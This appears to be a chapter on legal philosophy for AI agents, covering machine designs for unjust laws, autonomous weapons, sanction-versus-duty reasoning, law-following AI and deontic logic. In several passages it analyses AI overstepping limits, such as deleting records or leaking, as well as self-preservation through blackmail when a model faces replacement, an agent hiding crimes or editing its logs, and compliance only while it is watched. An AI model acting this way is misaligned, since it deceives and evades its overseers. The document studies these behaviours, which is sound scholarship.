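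The label also matters when someone later has to answer for the act. Beyleveld and Brownsword consider a defendant at a war crimes trial who pleads that his acts were legal at the time and that he would have been shot for refusing. A natural lawyer rejects the plea of legality but can still accept the plea of duress. The maker of the address-finding agent would have trouble with both pleas, because a later court might not accept the statute as a justification and software companies have rarely been threatened with violence for refusing.

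### Three machines and one order

These theories suggest at least three ways to build the ministry's agent.

A *threshold machine* itself applies something like Radbruch's formula, assessing each rule and treating any rule below the threshold as void. If it treats the address statute as void, it may conclude that the laws protecting the search are also void as applied here. It might then delete the records or warn the families.

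A *refusing machine* has a short list of grave wrongs that it will not commit, whatever the law requires. It refuses openly and takes no other action, such as deleting, deceiving or leaking. This design follows Aquinas's concern with what a person does on a ruler's orders, and leaves resistance to people. If the statute makes refusal an offence, the ministry or the maker may be liable. The design therefore allows the machine to depart from the law by refusing, but never by taking an unlawful step on its own judgment.

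A *referring machine* stops and asks a human when it detects a possible conflict between law and morality. This leaves the moral decision with somebody who can be held responsible for it. How well this works depends largely on who is asked, since the official who issued the order can be expected to uphold it.

All three can go wrong in two directions, so it helps to compare the detention order with a similar but harmless one. For example, a later government might order the same search so that it can compensate the minority.

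| Design | Search for detention | Search for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold machine | Refuses and may obstruct the search; complies fully if it misjudges the statute | May destroy records that people need to claim their money |
| Refusing machine | Refuses, but officials can search without it; complies if it does not recognise the wrong | May refuse, which delays payment |
| Referring machine | Complies if the human approves | Pays after a delay |

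The threshold machine is the only one that might save people whom the officials would otherwise find by hand. It also makes the most damaging mistakes, and there would probably be many of them. Suppose government agents receive a million lawful orders a year, of which ten command grave wrongs. A machine that recognises all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others raises about 1,010 flags, 99% of them mistaken. These mistakes would delay about 1,000 tasks if made by the refusing machine, but could lead the threshold machine to obstruct legitimate government about 1,000 times.

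The referring machine's 1,010 flags a year come to about four per working day, which a small office could handle. But reviewers who see about 100 false alarms for every real one get used to pressing "approve".

A machine that refuses but also refers doubtful cases seems the best of these options. Beyleveld and Brownsword offer a way to identify the doubtful cases. They think citizens can have a provisional duty to comply with a rule when people reasoning in good faith from shared principles still disagree about whether it is moral, provided the decision was also made in good faith and debate remains open. A disputed tax or planning rule would normally meet these conditions, but the address statute would not, because the lawmakers are locking up some of the people who would take part in the debate.

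Supporters of this design should admit that if the officials can find the addresses another way, the machine avoids taking part in the detentions but the families are detained anyway. Its refusal matters most when doing the search by hand would take thousands of clerks, some of whom might also refuse.

AI developers have had to make this choice for general-purpose models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic describes human conscience as a backstop in case the law permits something catastrophic or changes for the worse, and says it wants the models to preserve it. Under the constitution, a model may decline as a conscientious objector but should not resist through deception or sabotage. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct models not to engage in illegal activity. The September 2025 version also lists persecution and mass surveillance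 among the harms that models should never be used to facilitate. Both companies revise these documents, but the models described in these versions are closer to the refusing machine than to the threshold machine.

### A treaty clause about conscience

Where treaties are silent, the *Martens clause* in international law keeps people under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Slate's *What Do People Around the World Think About Killer Robots?* (2017) recounts that the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens introduced the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 because the written laws of war could not cover every case. Campaigners now apply it to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike.

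On the stronger reading, the clause is itself a legal test that a weapon can fail. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral, Legal Test* (2018) summarises a report which concludes that fully autonomous weapons fail it. *Why We Need A Pre-Emptive Ban On 'Killer Robots'*, a HuffPost UK article by the report's lead author, describes the clause as creating a legal duty to consider the moral implications of new technology. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would lack the compassion that restrains human killing and the judgment needed for unforeseen situations. As evidence of public conscience, it cites the opposition of more than 160 religious leaders, more than 20 Nobel peace laureates and the African Group at the United Nations.

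On the narrower reading, the clause is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Britain argued along these lines when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Britain accepted that a weapon was not lawful just because no treaty banned it, but said that anyone who called the weapon unlawful still had to point to a customary rule against it.

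A designer of military software would need different register entries for the two readings. The stronger reading requires someone to make a moral assessment before the entry can return an answer, as the constitutional ban on cruel punishments does. The entry for the narrower reading would refer to customary law, which depends on what states do and accept as binding. "Public conscience" might also be a social standard, like the Canadian test for obscenity. Opinion surveys would then be relevant evidence, and the views of Nobel laureates would count for less.

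Human Rights Watch treats the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because concerns under the Martens clause helped to motivate it. The ban is evidence that the clause can be a reason to make new law, but weaker evidence that the clause can ban a weapon by itself, because states still wrote a specific prohibition.

States have not agreed on an international instrument for autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that covers blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The month before, 163 states had supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's parties decide by consensus,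 so any one of them can block a text. When the talks opened, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel had signalled opposition to binding rules, and that the United States had proposed a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference president said that the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

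Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons even though no special treaty covers them. An attacker using any weapon must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

### Who answers for the machine's judgment

The weapons debate has also produced an objection to all moral judgment by machines. In Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues that machines cannot assess context as humans can or make the complex judgments that international law requires, and that nobody can hold an object accountable when things go wrong. The Geneva Conventions protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but a Red Cross legal adviser quoted by WGCU doubts that a weapon could recognise the signals that distinguish them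 from soldiers who are still fighting.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, disputes the claim about reliability. Human officials are biased, tired and weak-willed, and societies keep their courts even though judges sometimes err. Programmers can write a machine's rules at leisure, with colleagues and interest groups checking their work, whereas a soldier has to decide under fire. This is a good argument for machines that apply clear rules, but it is less convincing for the address statute, where the rule is clear and the problem is whether to apply it. MacIntosh accepts that this problem exists. He writes that understanding what law is partly means knowing that one should sometimes break it, so even a system that handles unambiguous rules might need to be able to decide whether to comply.

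A designer cannot escape the objection by building a machine that obeys every valid rule and makes no moral judgments, because somebody has still decided that the machine should find the addresses. They made that decision in advance, for every future statute at once. The positivists' separability thesis does not justify it, since the thesis leaves open whether anyone should obey a valid law. Beyleveld and Brownsword press a similar point against the nineteenth-century positivist John Austin, who feared that moral tests for law would lead to anarchy. A clear test for what counts as law prevents disorder only if people also accept that they should obey whatever passes it, which is itself an unattractive moral position.

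This reply shows that obedience isn't neutral, but a machine's moral judgment may still be poor, and Türk's worry about accountability remains. The refusing machine addresses that worry better than the threshold machine because people write its list of grave wrongs in advance and can publish it, defend it and answer for what it leaves out. A refusal also leaves a record, and any official who then orders the search another way has to do so in their own name. But a government able to pass the address statute may also be able to order the maker to shorten the list.

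## Choosing the machine's reason to obey: sanction or duty

Most of the rules a machine encounters are like the white-line rule, which is valid, morally harmless and sometimes inconvenient. Few are as wicked as the address statute. In variant B the cyclist is riding at 12 mph, so exception (f) does not apply, and neither do the other seven. Overtaking across the line would save the passenger time but break the law, so the designer has to decide what should keep the car behind the cyclist.

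The car could stay back because crossing might lead to a penalty, or because the rule forbids it. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about which of these reasons explains legal obligation, and the choice between them affects how the car drives.

### Being obliged and having an obligation

In 1832, John Austin treated laws as the commands of a sovereign who is able and willing to punish disobedience. On his account, having a legal duty means being liable to that punishment. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wants to know the law to look at it as would a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences. Holmes instead defined a legal duty as a prediction that a court will make people suffer if they do, or fail to do, a certain thing.

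Hart objected that being obliged to do something is different from having an obligation to do it. If a gunman demands someone's money and threatens to shoot, the victim is obliged to hand it over but has no obligation to. Conversely, a driver whom nobody will ever catch still has an obligation to keep to the left of the line. Saying so would be a contradiction if "obligation" only meant that punishment was likely.

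Hart explained the difference through the *internal point of view*. People who take this view of a rule judge their own and others' conduct by it, criticise breaches, and give the rule as their reason for complying. They need not think the rule morally good, and may accept it out of habit or long-term self-interest. Hart thought a legal system could survive if private citizens obeyed it only out of fear, but only if its officials accepted shared standards for identifying the law.

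Raz added that a rule can provide an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, rather than simply a weighty consideration. If the white-line rule merely outweighed a time saving worth £1.50, a saving worth £1,500 might outweigh the rule, but if the rule excludes time savings, their size makes no difference. This fits Raz's account of authority, on which a rule replaces the weighing that went into it. Exclusionary reasons have a limited scope, however. The white-line rule does not exclude the need to avoid an accident, which is one of the rule's exceptions.

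### Two cars behind one cyclist

Suppose overtaking the cyclist saves the passenger time worth £1.50, and the fine for crossing the line is £100. Both figures are invented.

The *penalty car*, a version of the controller that minimises expected penalties, follows Holmes. It crosses whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine, which happens when the chance of detection is below 1.5%.

The *duty car* follows Hart and Raz. It lists its available actions (overtake, stop or keep following the cyclist) and checks each against the law. Overtaking would breach the duty to keep the line on the right, and stopping there is banned, so the car rules out both. It compares gains only after this check, to choose how far behind the cyclist to drive.

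| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Penalty car | Duty car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | Crosses | Stays |
| 1% | £1 | Crosses | Stays |
| 2% | £2 | Stays | Stays |

The duty car still takes the passenger's time into account. If the cyclist slows to 9 mph and crossing is safe and necessary, overtaking becomes lawful and it overtakes. But its calculation does not include the chance of detection, whereas the penalty car does better whenever that chance falls. If its designers let the penalty car choose its own routes or edit its own logs, it can improve its result by taking roads without cameras and omitting the crossing from its logs.

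### The case for putting a price on the breach

The simplest way to make the penalty car obey is to raise the fine. At a 1% chance of detection, any fine above £150 keeps the car behind the cyclist. If a crossing causes average harm *H* and the police detect a proportion *p* of crossings, a fine of *H*/*p* makes the expected fine equal to the harm. The penalty car then crosses only when the gain exceeds the harm, which many economists would consider the right outcome. But white-line law has no exception for drivers who gain more than others lose, so even with a perfectly set fine, the car would still make some crossings that the law prohibits.

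Bryan Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017) defends the Holmesian approach, arguing that profit-seeking firms will design robots around the legal liability they expect, not around answers to moral puzzles such as the trolley problem. This prediction is plausible. A firm whose cars faced the choice above a million times a year, at a 1% chance of detection, would pay about £1 million in fines for time savings worth £1.5 million. If its customers paid for those savings, the firm would profit from breaking the law. Anyone who accepts Casey's prediction should therefore want regulators to get the liability right.

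*Remedies for Robots* (2019), by Mark Lemley and Casey, examines what courts should do after a robot causes harm. Robots feel no shame, so a court order changes what a robot does only if it changes something the robot's program counts as a cost or changes what the robot's makers do. The Holmesian design has an advantage here because a car with an explicit cost formula responds predictably to a higher fine.

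In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) counts both works among the more optimistic treatments of the Holmesian design, and is more doubtful about applying it to advanced AI agents. Punishing such an agent might mean disabling it, confiscating its assets or banning it from certain activities. Kolt objects that developers who think like Holmes's bad man have little reason to build in sanctions that could lose them business. People might also be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even if they could, the threat might not deter the agent, because its motivations may differ greatly from those of humans and corporations.

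These objections have little force against the penalty car, because regulators can sanction its maker, engineers can switch it off, and its designer wrote the formula that makes fines matter. The objections are more serious for a software agent whose motivations come from training, because nobody can point to the line of code that makes a fine affect its decisions.

Kolt also quotes a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system the world's financial data, all its laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects the system to find new ways of exploiting the rules, some of which people might never understand or even notice. Kolt concludes that sanctions would fail here because people can't punish exploits they don't notice. Kolt suggests that an agent with an internal point of view might respect the spirit of the law as well as its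 letter.

Hart's idea cannot fully support that suggestion. The duty car also maximises gains among lawful actions, so Schneier's system could pass the same filter. For example, a car could drive close behind the cyclist until he slowed to 10 mph and then overtake under exception (f). The rule against careless driving would probably prohibit this, but Schneier is worried about cases that no rule covers. Accepting a rule as a standard does not by itself commit anyone to promoting its purpose, so a designer who wants the machine to promote that purpose has to build this in separately.

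### Henchmen and law-following agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) turns the contrast between Holmes and Hart into a policy proposal. It argues that the law should require AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings, to refuse unlawful actions even when their principal (the person they act for) orders those actions or would profit from them. The proposal mainly concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Earlier proposals often had engineers translate a few rules into code. The paper points out that language models can already read and reason about legal texts with some reliability, so an agent could find and apply the law itself.

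O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative an *AI henchman*. A henchman is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever doing so serves the principal's interests overall. It may still obey most laws, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police. Henchmen could be more effective criminals than people. They would have no selfish reason to testify against their principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, their memories could be erasable, and they might hide their crimes even from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some demand for henchmen, because every legal constraint limits what an agent can do for its principal.

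The legal scholar David Luban distinguishes Holmes's bad man from a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, then refuses to pay damages and obstructs their collection. O'Keefe and colleagues think henchmen are closer to the very bad man. The penalty car remains a bad man rather than a very bad one only as long as its designers prevent it from tampering with its logs.

The proposal is strongest for agents that work for governments. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who secretly orders military AI agents to kill an election rival. Human officers might refuse, partly because they could go to prison, but that threat would not obviously deter software. Hart's view that officials must accept the law as a shared standard also supports the proposal. A legal system could survive many citizens who behave like penalty cars, but it may not survive if software that behaves this way takes over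 officials' work.

The law already relies on more than penalties to govern human agents and companies. Human agents have no duty to follow unlawful instructions. Companies can incorporate only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve those that repeatedly break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly want AI agents to be designed to follow the law.

However, as the address search showed, the proposal protects people from officials who break the law but not from unjust laws. A designer who wants protection from both has to add the refusing machine's list of grave wrongs.

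### Which laws, and how much risk

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and do not insist that agents follow every law. They say that avoiding murder matters far more than avoiding jaywalking. The white-line rule would presumably rank low for a general-purpose agent, although it is central for a car.

They also do not require certainty that each action is lawful. They would probably let an agent take some actions that it predicts may be unlawful, because it is often hard to tell how a law applies and because legal systems develop partly through disobedience. They do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

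Legal risk in this sense is the chance that an action is unlawful, not the chance that anyone detects it. Suppose the car's sensors leave a 5% chance that the cyclist is riding at 10 mph or less, and all the other conditions for exception (f) are met. Crossing then has a 95% chance of being unlawful, even on a road where nobody would see it.

Small risks also accumulate. An agent that accepts a 1% chance of breaking the law in each of 10,000 actions will break it 100 times on average. That might be tolerable for parking rules but not for fraud, so the acceptable risk should depend on how serious the breach would be.

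An agent could estimate the risk by predicting how a court would rule. This uses Holmes's idea of prediction to find out what the law requires, without adopting the bad man's motive for obeying it. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let the agent count its chances of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful. They also note that many rules binding the executive rarely come before a court, so prediction gives little guidance on them.

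Strict obedience also has drawbacks. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. One theme was that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may have written some rules without expecting full enforcement, and machines that always obey would give those rules effects that nobody intended. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn to refuse men's requests more often than women's because men commit more violent crime, and that this could itself be unlawful discrimination.

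Some participants thought ordinary liability could give private firms enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted this because insurers will pay many of the claims, and insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much in cybersecurity, a comparable field. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

### Duties without rights

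O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat AI agents as *legal actors*, meaning that it would attribute actions to the agents themselves and impose duties on them. Legal persons also have rights, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can have duties without rights, or rights without duties. The law protects young children, for example, while imposing few duties on them, so it could do the reverse for an AI agent. To those who think of AI agents as mere tools, they reply that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to.

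Slavery is the historical example of imposing duties on people without giving them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and reject slavery as a model. They leave open whether AI agents might one day deserve legal protection.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that existing law has workable models for AI agents. Spanish law recognises entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and communities of property owners, which have tax numbers, can hold separate assets and can be sued in their own name. Authorised unit trusts in Britain are similar, and the financial regulator can suspend or revoke their authorisation. An AI agent could likewise have its own fund for paying damages and need a licence to operate. These examples show where compensation could come from and who could withdraw permission. But people manage the funds and trusts,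 so the examples don't show that imposing a duty on software would change its behaviour.

Some participants at the Cambridge workshop feared that calling an AI agent a legal actor would draw attention away from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues had already argued in their 2025 article that developers and principals should have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Other participants thought duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair decision about whether an agent broke the law might require a right to a lawyer, a right of appeal and access to legal defences. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this in the workshop proceedings, but think that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

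A designer can build the duty car without settling whether the duty belongs to the car, its maker or its user, because the car can filter out unlawful actions in each case.

### Reading intent and knowledge

Section 36 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* describes the white-line offence without reference to intention or knowledge. Many other offences have a *mental element*, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Suppose a software agent selling a used van tells the buyer in writing that the van has had one owner, when it has had three. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, this is a deceptive business practice only if the seller knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

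O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence about an AI agent's mental state. A court could presume that an agent knows whatever was in its input, much as the law presumes that a company knows what is in its records. If the input included the van's service history, the court would presume that the agent knew about the three owners. This rule is easy to apply but can attribute too much knowledge to the agent. If the agent received 5,000 pages of records, the relevant line might have had no effect on what it wrote.

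The agent's instructions and the methods developers used to shape its behaviour are evidence of intent. For example, the user may have told the agent to say whatever would close the sale. The agent's written reasoning may also be evidence. If the agent wrote that the buyer would pay less for a van with three owners, the false statement looks deliberate. But models' written reasoning does not always reflect how they reached their output, so the absence of such a note is weak evidence of innocence. Researchers hope to learn more from a model's internal computations, including whether the model foresaw a consequence.

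What this evidence should establish depends on what a mental state is. *Realists* want to know what the subject's mental state actually was. *Interpretivists* about the mind (a different group from Dworkin's followers) attribute whichever beliefs and intentions best explain and predict the subject's behaviour. Workshop participants split evenly between these views for humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI. Interpretivism makes the question easier to investigate, because an attributed intention can be tested against what the agent does next.

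O'Keefe and colleagues also consider dropping the mental element for AI agents. An agent that never makes false statements when selling things complies with the law on deceptive sales, whatever its mental state. This is a sensible design target for the van seller, but it does not work for every offence, because intent sometimes makes an otherwise innocent act criminal. Buying fertiliser is normally lawful, but buying it to make a bomb is not, and a rule that ignored intent would have to ban both purchases or allow both.

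### What behaviour can show

An inspector who watched the penalty car and the duty car only on roads with many cameras would see no difference, because the penalty car crosses only where the chance of detection is below 1.5%. A good test would therefore keep the cyclist, the road and the oncoming traffic the same and vary only the apparent chance of detection. If the car crosses more often when that chance is low, it is responding to penalties. If its behaviour stays the same, that is weaker evidence that it is following a duty, because the car may have recognised the test and behaved as if someone were watching.

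Hernandez Delgado makes a similar point about *performative compliance*, in which an agent obeys the law only while it appears to be observed. The paper cites 2025 experiments in which Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from every major developer sometimes chose harmful actions such as blackmail, and did so less often, but still did so, when explicitly told not to. The scenarios were artificial, but the experiments show that a model can acknowledge a rule in its reasoning and then break it.

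Hernandez Delgado concludes that O'Keefe and colleagues have not shown that law is easier to build into an AI system than moral values are. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may exploit loopholes, while one that follows its spirit must make the kind of value judgments that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. The second half of this objection goes a little too far, since working out what a legislature was trying to achieve is a narrower task than deciding what is good. But the main point is sound, because the legitimacy of democratic law is a reason to train AI systems to follow it but does not affect whether that training will succeed.

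For Hart, the internal point of view involves judging conduct as well as complying, so further signs of it might be that a car reports its own accidental crossings and classifies other cars' crossings as breaches, even when neither affects its penalties. But developers can also train a system to produce these outputs. Kolt notes that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose, and doubts that researchers could easily distinguish an agent that regards itself as bound by law from one that merely complies.

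O'Keefe and colleagues do not think a designer needs to make that distinction. An agent can behave like someone who accepts the law as binding, whatever its mental state. An engineer can check more than the duty car's behaviour by reading its program and confirming that the chance of detection is not an input. There is currently no comparable check for trained models, so regulators have to rely more on monitoring after release and on the power to withdraw an agent from use. Hernandez Delgado recommends both because legal systems never assume that everyone will obey. Hart thought that sanctions protect those who obey willingly from those who do not. A regulator can therefore require the duty car's design and still fine the maker when it fails.

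## Writing obligations in a formal logic

The duty car rules out unlawful actions before it compares gains, so its program has to infer what the law requires from general rules and particular facts. For example, "Keep every solid white line on your right" and "The line ahead is solid and white" seem to imply that the driver must keep the line ahead on the right.

In 1938 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described a puzzle about such inferences, known as *Jørgensen's dilemma*, in a passage quoted in *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma* (Karpov, 2013). An inference, as usually defined, leads from sentences that can be true or false to another such sentence. Commands are neither true nor false, so no command should follow from anything. Yet a driver who accepted both premises above and rejected the conclusion would have made some kind of mistake. If the puzzle has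 no solution, the car's program only applies a convention that its programmer chose and does not derive legal requirements.

### Issuing a rule and reporting one

One response separates a norm from a statement about a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example "You may park here for one hour". An official with authority over the street can say this to grant permission. A passer-by can say it to report what the local rules already allow, and that report is true or false. Some philosophers add that the official's words can do both, because granting the permission also makes it true that the driver may park.

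The minister who made Schedule 9 issued a norm. A statement in the source register that Schedule 9 requires vehicles to keep the line on their right is a report of that norm, and an auditor can check whether it is true. The program can therefore reason about such reports without assuming that the norms themselves are true.

Suppose one provision requires the car to do *p* and another requires it to do *q*. Those two facts don't settle whether the law requires the car to do both together, or what it requires if the car can't do both. Logicians have tried two approaches to explaining how norms combine. The older one treats statements of obligation as true or false and adds them to ordinary logic. The newer one leaves norms without truth values and defines which obligations a set of them produces in a given situation.

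### Standard deontic logic

*Deontic logic* is the formal logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Its modern form dates from work by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. The best-known version, *standard deontic logic*, takes the obligation operator, O, as basic and defines the other two from it using "not", written ¬.

- O*p*: it is obligatory that *p*
- P*p*: it is permitted that *p*, defined as ¬O¬*p* (*p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)
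- F*p*: it is forbidden that *p*, defined as O¬*p* (*p* is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

The system adds two axioms to ordinary logic. The arrow → means "if … then", in the limited sense that *p* → *q* is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false.

- Axiom K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- Axiom D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

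There is also a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory, which logicians keep mainly because it simplifies the mathematics.

Logicians define when O*p* is true by considering all the ways things could go, called possible worlds, and marking some as acceptable. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and P*p* is true if *p* holds in at least one. Axiom D holds because at least one world must be acceptable, and no world contains both *p* and ¬*p*. The actual world need not be acceptable, so O*p* does not imply *p*. This is the right result, because people break rules.

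The system has some odd consequences. If the car ought to stay on its side of the line, then it ought to stay or hit the cyclist, because every acceptable world in which it stays is also one in which it stays or hits the cyclist. In the original version of this problem, which the Danish jurist Alf Ross published in 1941, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Some logicians think the result is harmless, because nobody who knew the stronger duty would bother to mention the weaker one. But a planner that collected derived duties as separate goals could count hitting the cyclist as meeting one of them.

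### A car that has already crossed

Suppose the car's sensors put the cyclist's speed at 10 mph and the car pulls out across the line. The estimate then rises to 12 mph, and no exception applies. The specification contains two rules about signalling, invented for this example. A car that stays behind the cyclist should not show its right-hand signal, because that would mislead the traffic behind. A car that leaves its side of the line should show it. Let *s* mean that the car stays on its side of the line and *r* that it shows the signal:

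1. O*s* (the car ought to stay)
2. O(*s* → ¬*r*) (it ought to be that if the car stays, it does not signal)
3. ¬*s* → O*r* (if the car does not stay, it ought to signal)
4. ¬*s* (the car does not stay)

Rule 3 is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that arises when somebody has broken another obligation. The four statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963, with a similar story about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, that standard deontic logic cannot preserve both features. The contradiction takes four more steps:

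5. O*s* → O¬*r* (from 2, by axiom K)
6. O¬*r* (from 1 and 5)
7. O*r* (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬*r* (from 7, by axiom D)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The program could therefore derive that the car ought to brake, that it ought to accelerate and that it ought to hit the cyclist. This problem arises only while the car is on the wrong side of the road, when it most needs an instruction.

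If a designer tries to avoid the problem by dropping deontic logic and making *s* a fixed constraint, the planner will find no solution when the car is already over the line, because no plan can satisfy *s*. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, say that norms differ from other constraints mainly because agents can violate them.

Rewriting the rules does not help much. Rule 3 could take the same form as rule 2, O(¬*s* → *r*). But that formula follows from rule 1 alone, because the car stays in every acceptable world and a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. O(¬*s* → ¬*r*) follows for the same reason, so the logic would accept "if you leave, signal" and "if you leave, don't signal" equally. Rule 2 could instead take the form of rule 3, *s* → O¬*r*. This removes the contradiction, but the rewritten rule follows from the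 fact that the car has not stayed. The program can also still derive O*s* and O*r*, and therefore that the car ought to stay behind the cyclist with its indicator flashing, which nobody intended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls a result of this kind the *pragmatic oddity*.

Dropping axiom D is worse, because the rest of the system then makes everything obligatory as soon as any two duties conflict, even though O*r* and O¬*r* can both hold without formally contradicting each other. The council's lane order and Schedule 9 would make everything obligatory in this way if no exception or conflict rule separated them.

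### Ranking the possible worlds

The first repair replaces the division into acceptable and unacceptable worlds with a ranking. It also adds a conditional obligation, O(*q* | *p*), as a basic notion of its own. Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 that this is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. For the car, a suitable ranking from best to worst is:

1. The car stays and does not signal.
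2. The car stays and signals.
3. The car leaves and signals.
4. The car leaves and does not signal.

The car stays in the best world overall, does not signal in the best world where it stays, and signals in the best world where it leaves. All three rules are therefore true, and adding the fact that the car has left creates no contradiction.

On this account, however, "if the car leaves, it ought to signal" and "the car leaves" do not together imply "the car ought to signal", because the best world overall is still the one where the car stays. Logicians call the missing inference *factual detachment*. The ranking of worlds does support *deontic detachment*, which derives "the car ought not to signal" from "the car ought to stay" and "if the car stays, it ought not to signal". Accepting both inferences without restriction would bring back Chisholm's contradiction.

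Many supporters of ranked worlds therefore allow factual detachment only when the condition is *settled*, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Until the car crosses the line, it ought to stay and not signal. Once it has crossed, the program discards the worlds where the car stayed, and the car signals in the best one left. The discarded worlds no longer affect the program's instructions, so a separate log has to record that the car broke its duty.

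José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish two senses of "settled", what is fixed given the agent's decisions and what would be fixed whatever the agent decided. In their system, a car that has decided to overtake a cyclist has an ideal obligation to stay behind the cyclist without signalling and an actual obligation to signal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes obligations too easy to escape, since an agent could replace its duty just by deciding to break it. The objection matters in practice for machines because planners commit to manoeuvres several seconds ahead, and a planner that counted its own plan as settled would stop searching for ways to stay behind the cyclist.

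But if the program waits until the wheels cross the line, the signal comes too late to warn anybody. One solution is to give the conditional duty directly to the controller, as a standing instruction to signal whenever the car starts to move out. The controller can then signal without the program first concluding that the car ought to, and the duty to stay remains in place until the car has crossed.

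The ranking must also account for risk. John Horty imagines an agent who can keep $5 or gamble it. If the agent gambles, they either win another $5 or lose everything. The best world is one where the agent gambled and won, so ranking worlds by money makes gambling obligatory. Similarly, if the car ranked worlds only by their outcomes, the best one might be a world where it overtook on a blind bend and met nobody. The designer needs to rank the car's possible actions, with their risks, as well as the outcomes.

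### Treating rules as pairs

*Input/output logic* is the newer approach to Jørgensen's dilemma. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) set out to handle conditional norms without assuming that directives have truth values. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) explains the motive, which is that people can respect a norm, break it or judge it by another norm, and it can be in force or not, but it makes no sense to call it true.

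Each rule is a pair (*a*, *x*), where *a* is the situation in which the rule applies and *x* is what it requires. The program receives facts as input and returns obligations as output. The three rules become:

- (always, *s*)
- (*s*, ¬*r*)
- (¬*s*, *r*)

When the car has crossed, the input is ¬*s*. The first and third pairs apply, and the output is *s* and *r*. This output is consistent, but it shows the pragmatic oddity again.

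The result also depends on which version of the logic the designer uses. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) lists four main output operators. The simplest applies each rule once. A second adds reasoning by cases, a third feeds the output back in as further input, and the fourth does both. With feedback, the output *s* triggers the second pair and adds ¬*r*, so the output contradicts itself. Without feedback, a car that has not yet crossed learns that it ought to stay but not that it ought to keep its signal off. (The paper's title refers to translating these operators into satisfiability problems, for which fast general-purpose solvers exist.)

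*Constrained* input/output logic deals with the contradiction by leaving rules out. The program finds every maximal set of rules whose output is consistent with the facts, and keeps only the obligations that all these sets produce. Here any set containing (always, *s*) produces *s*, which is inconsistent with ¬*s*. The only maximal set therefore contains the two signalling rules. Its output is *r*, so the car ought to signal and has no duty to do the impossible.

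The same method limits the effect of the conflict on the road with the lane closure. Suppose one pair requires the right-hand lane, another forbids it, and a third sets a speed limit. The two largest consistent sets each contain one lane rule and the speed limit. Only the speed limit appears in both outputs, so the program returns the speed limit but no answer about the lane. The designer can then apply the rules about rank, specificity and date to choose between the two sets.

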